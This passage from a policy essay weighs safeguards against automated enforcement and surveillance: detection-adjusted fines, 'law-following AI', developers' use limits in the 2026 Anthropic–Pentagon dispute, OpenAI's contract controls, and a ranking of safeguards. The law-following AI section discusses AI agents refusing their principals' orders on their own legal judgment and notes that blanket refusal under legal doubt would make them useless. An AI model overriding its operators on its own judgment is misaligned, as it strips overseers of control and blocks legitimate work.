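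Legislators could also make penalties fall automatically as detection improves. They would set an expected penalty, *T*, and the fine would be

*f* = *T*/*p*,

where *p* is the detection rate. The difficulty is measuring *p*. An agency that wanted higher fines could report a low detection rate, so somebody else would have to estimate it from an independent survey of violations. France's reduced speeding fines and New York's $50 camera tickets are precedents for milder penalties, but no legislature appears to have adopted a formula like this.

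A simpler rule would count all violations of the same kind as one until the first notice arrives. The driver who passed a new camera for two weeks would then owe one fine instead of 16.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace officials who might have refused an order, one remedy is to build machines that can also refuse. O'Keefe and co-authors proposed this in 2025 under the name "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they want AI agents designed to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the person or organisation in charge. They base this on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law", so an employee who commits a crime on the boss's instructions is still responsible for it.

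The order in Zhengzhou would have been easy for an AI system to judge, because it could have checked the depositors' health records and refused to turn their codes red. Robodebt would have been harder, because government lawyers had only warned that income averaging might be unlawful. If the system had deferred to the ministry, it would have sent the notices, but it would be useless if it refused every order with some legal doubt.

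*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may permit actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may usually follow one person down a street without a warrant, and each step may be just as lawful when software follows everybody.

Law-following AI does not protect people from a repressive law. In Budapest, such a system would have helped to identify the Pride marchers if the statute allowed it, and in Tehran it would send the headscarf warnings. It also would not stop a government that can train its own model, or retrain someone else's, to ignore the law. Nobody has yet tested law-following AI in a real enforcement agency, so the case for it is still theoretical.

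### Developers' limits and the Pentagon

Developers can also refuse to supply AI for certain uses, even lawful ones. In 2026 this led to a public dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not drop two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

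Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards.

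The defence secretary ordered the label the next day, 27 February. The department then cancelled its contracts with the company and stopped other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was illegal retaliation for the company's speech. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the ruling but noted that it did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech.

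On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not the company's opinions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably do so.

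OpenAI, a rival, had meanwhile signed a contract with the department. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published two days after Amodei's statement, allows "all lawful purposes" but lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses that OpenAI won't support. Wording added in March forbids the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI keeps the models on its own cloud service, runs software to detect forbidden uses and involves staff with security clearance. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

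These controls are more practical than a written promise, but outsiders can't check how they work in a classified system. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* questions how the words "intentional" and "deliberate" apply to information about Americans that turns up incidentally in large datasets. An analyst searching purchased phone location data for one foreign suspect might see the locations of thousands of Americans without intending to monitor any of them.

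### Should companies decide?

Many people who dislike mass surveillance also dislike letting a company set the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The objection is strongest when a supplier could switch off or restrict a system that soldiers already depend on. Amodei conceded that military decisions belong to the department.

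The argument is weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, because the government can then choose another supplier, as it did. That switch also shows that one company's refusal provides little protection. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, praised the companies' limits, but in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he said that basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy and called on lawmakers to put the limits into law.

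Tegmark is right that the law should eventually set the limits. Companies can change their policies or lose a contract, and von Ungern-Sternberg warns that automated enforcement already tends to give digital companies more power. But legislators may take years to act. Until then, a developer that refuses to support a harmful use can delay it and make it public, though the developer gives something up by refusing.

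### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how much evidence there is that they work, from most to least. The order is a judgement, since hardly anyone has compared them directly.

| Safeguard | State of the evidence | Does it depend on a government that accepts limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Court review | Has ended whole systems, though after years | Yes, the government has to obey |
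| Independent audits | Have repeatedly found serious faults | Yes, someone has to act on them |
| Short retention of data | Follows from simple arithmetic, but few studies of actual misuse | Yes at first, but deleted records stay deleted |
| Human review | Many experiments with mixed results, better for experts | Yes |
| Right to a human decision | Some court victories for individuals | Yes |
| Bans on particular uses | Clear when the equipment is gone, patchy under the AI Act | Yes |
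| Expiry dates | Some powers lapsed, others were renewed | Yes |
| Separating fines from budgets | Suggestive results from one American state | Yes |
| Public registers | Authorities often leave them incomplete | Yes |
| Developers' limits | One major dispute, in which a rival stepped in | Partly |
| Penalties that fall as detection rises | Theory and loose precedents | Yes |
| Law-following AI | Theory only | Partly |

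Most of these safeguards work best where the government already accepts adverse court rulings and critical press coverage. Russia, for example, lost the case over facial recognition in the Moscow metro and ignored the judgment. A ruler who controls the judges can also appoint the auditors and renew any power that is due to expire.

The two safeguards marked "partly" could restrain an unwilling government, but only until it can build, buy or retrain a model that does what it wants. Deletion also protects people, because a new government can start collecting data again on its first day but can't search for last year's protesters in records that no longer exist. Retention limits are therefore most useful if a country adopts them before its government wants to misuse the data.
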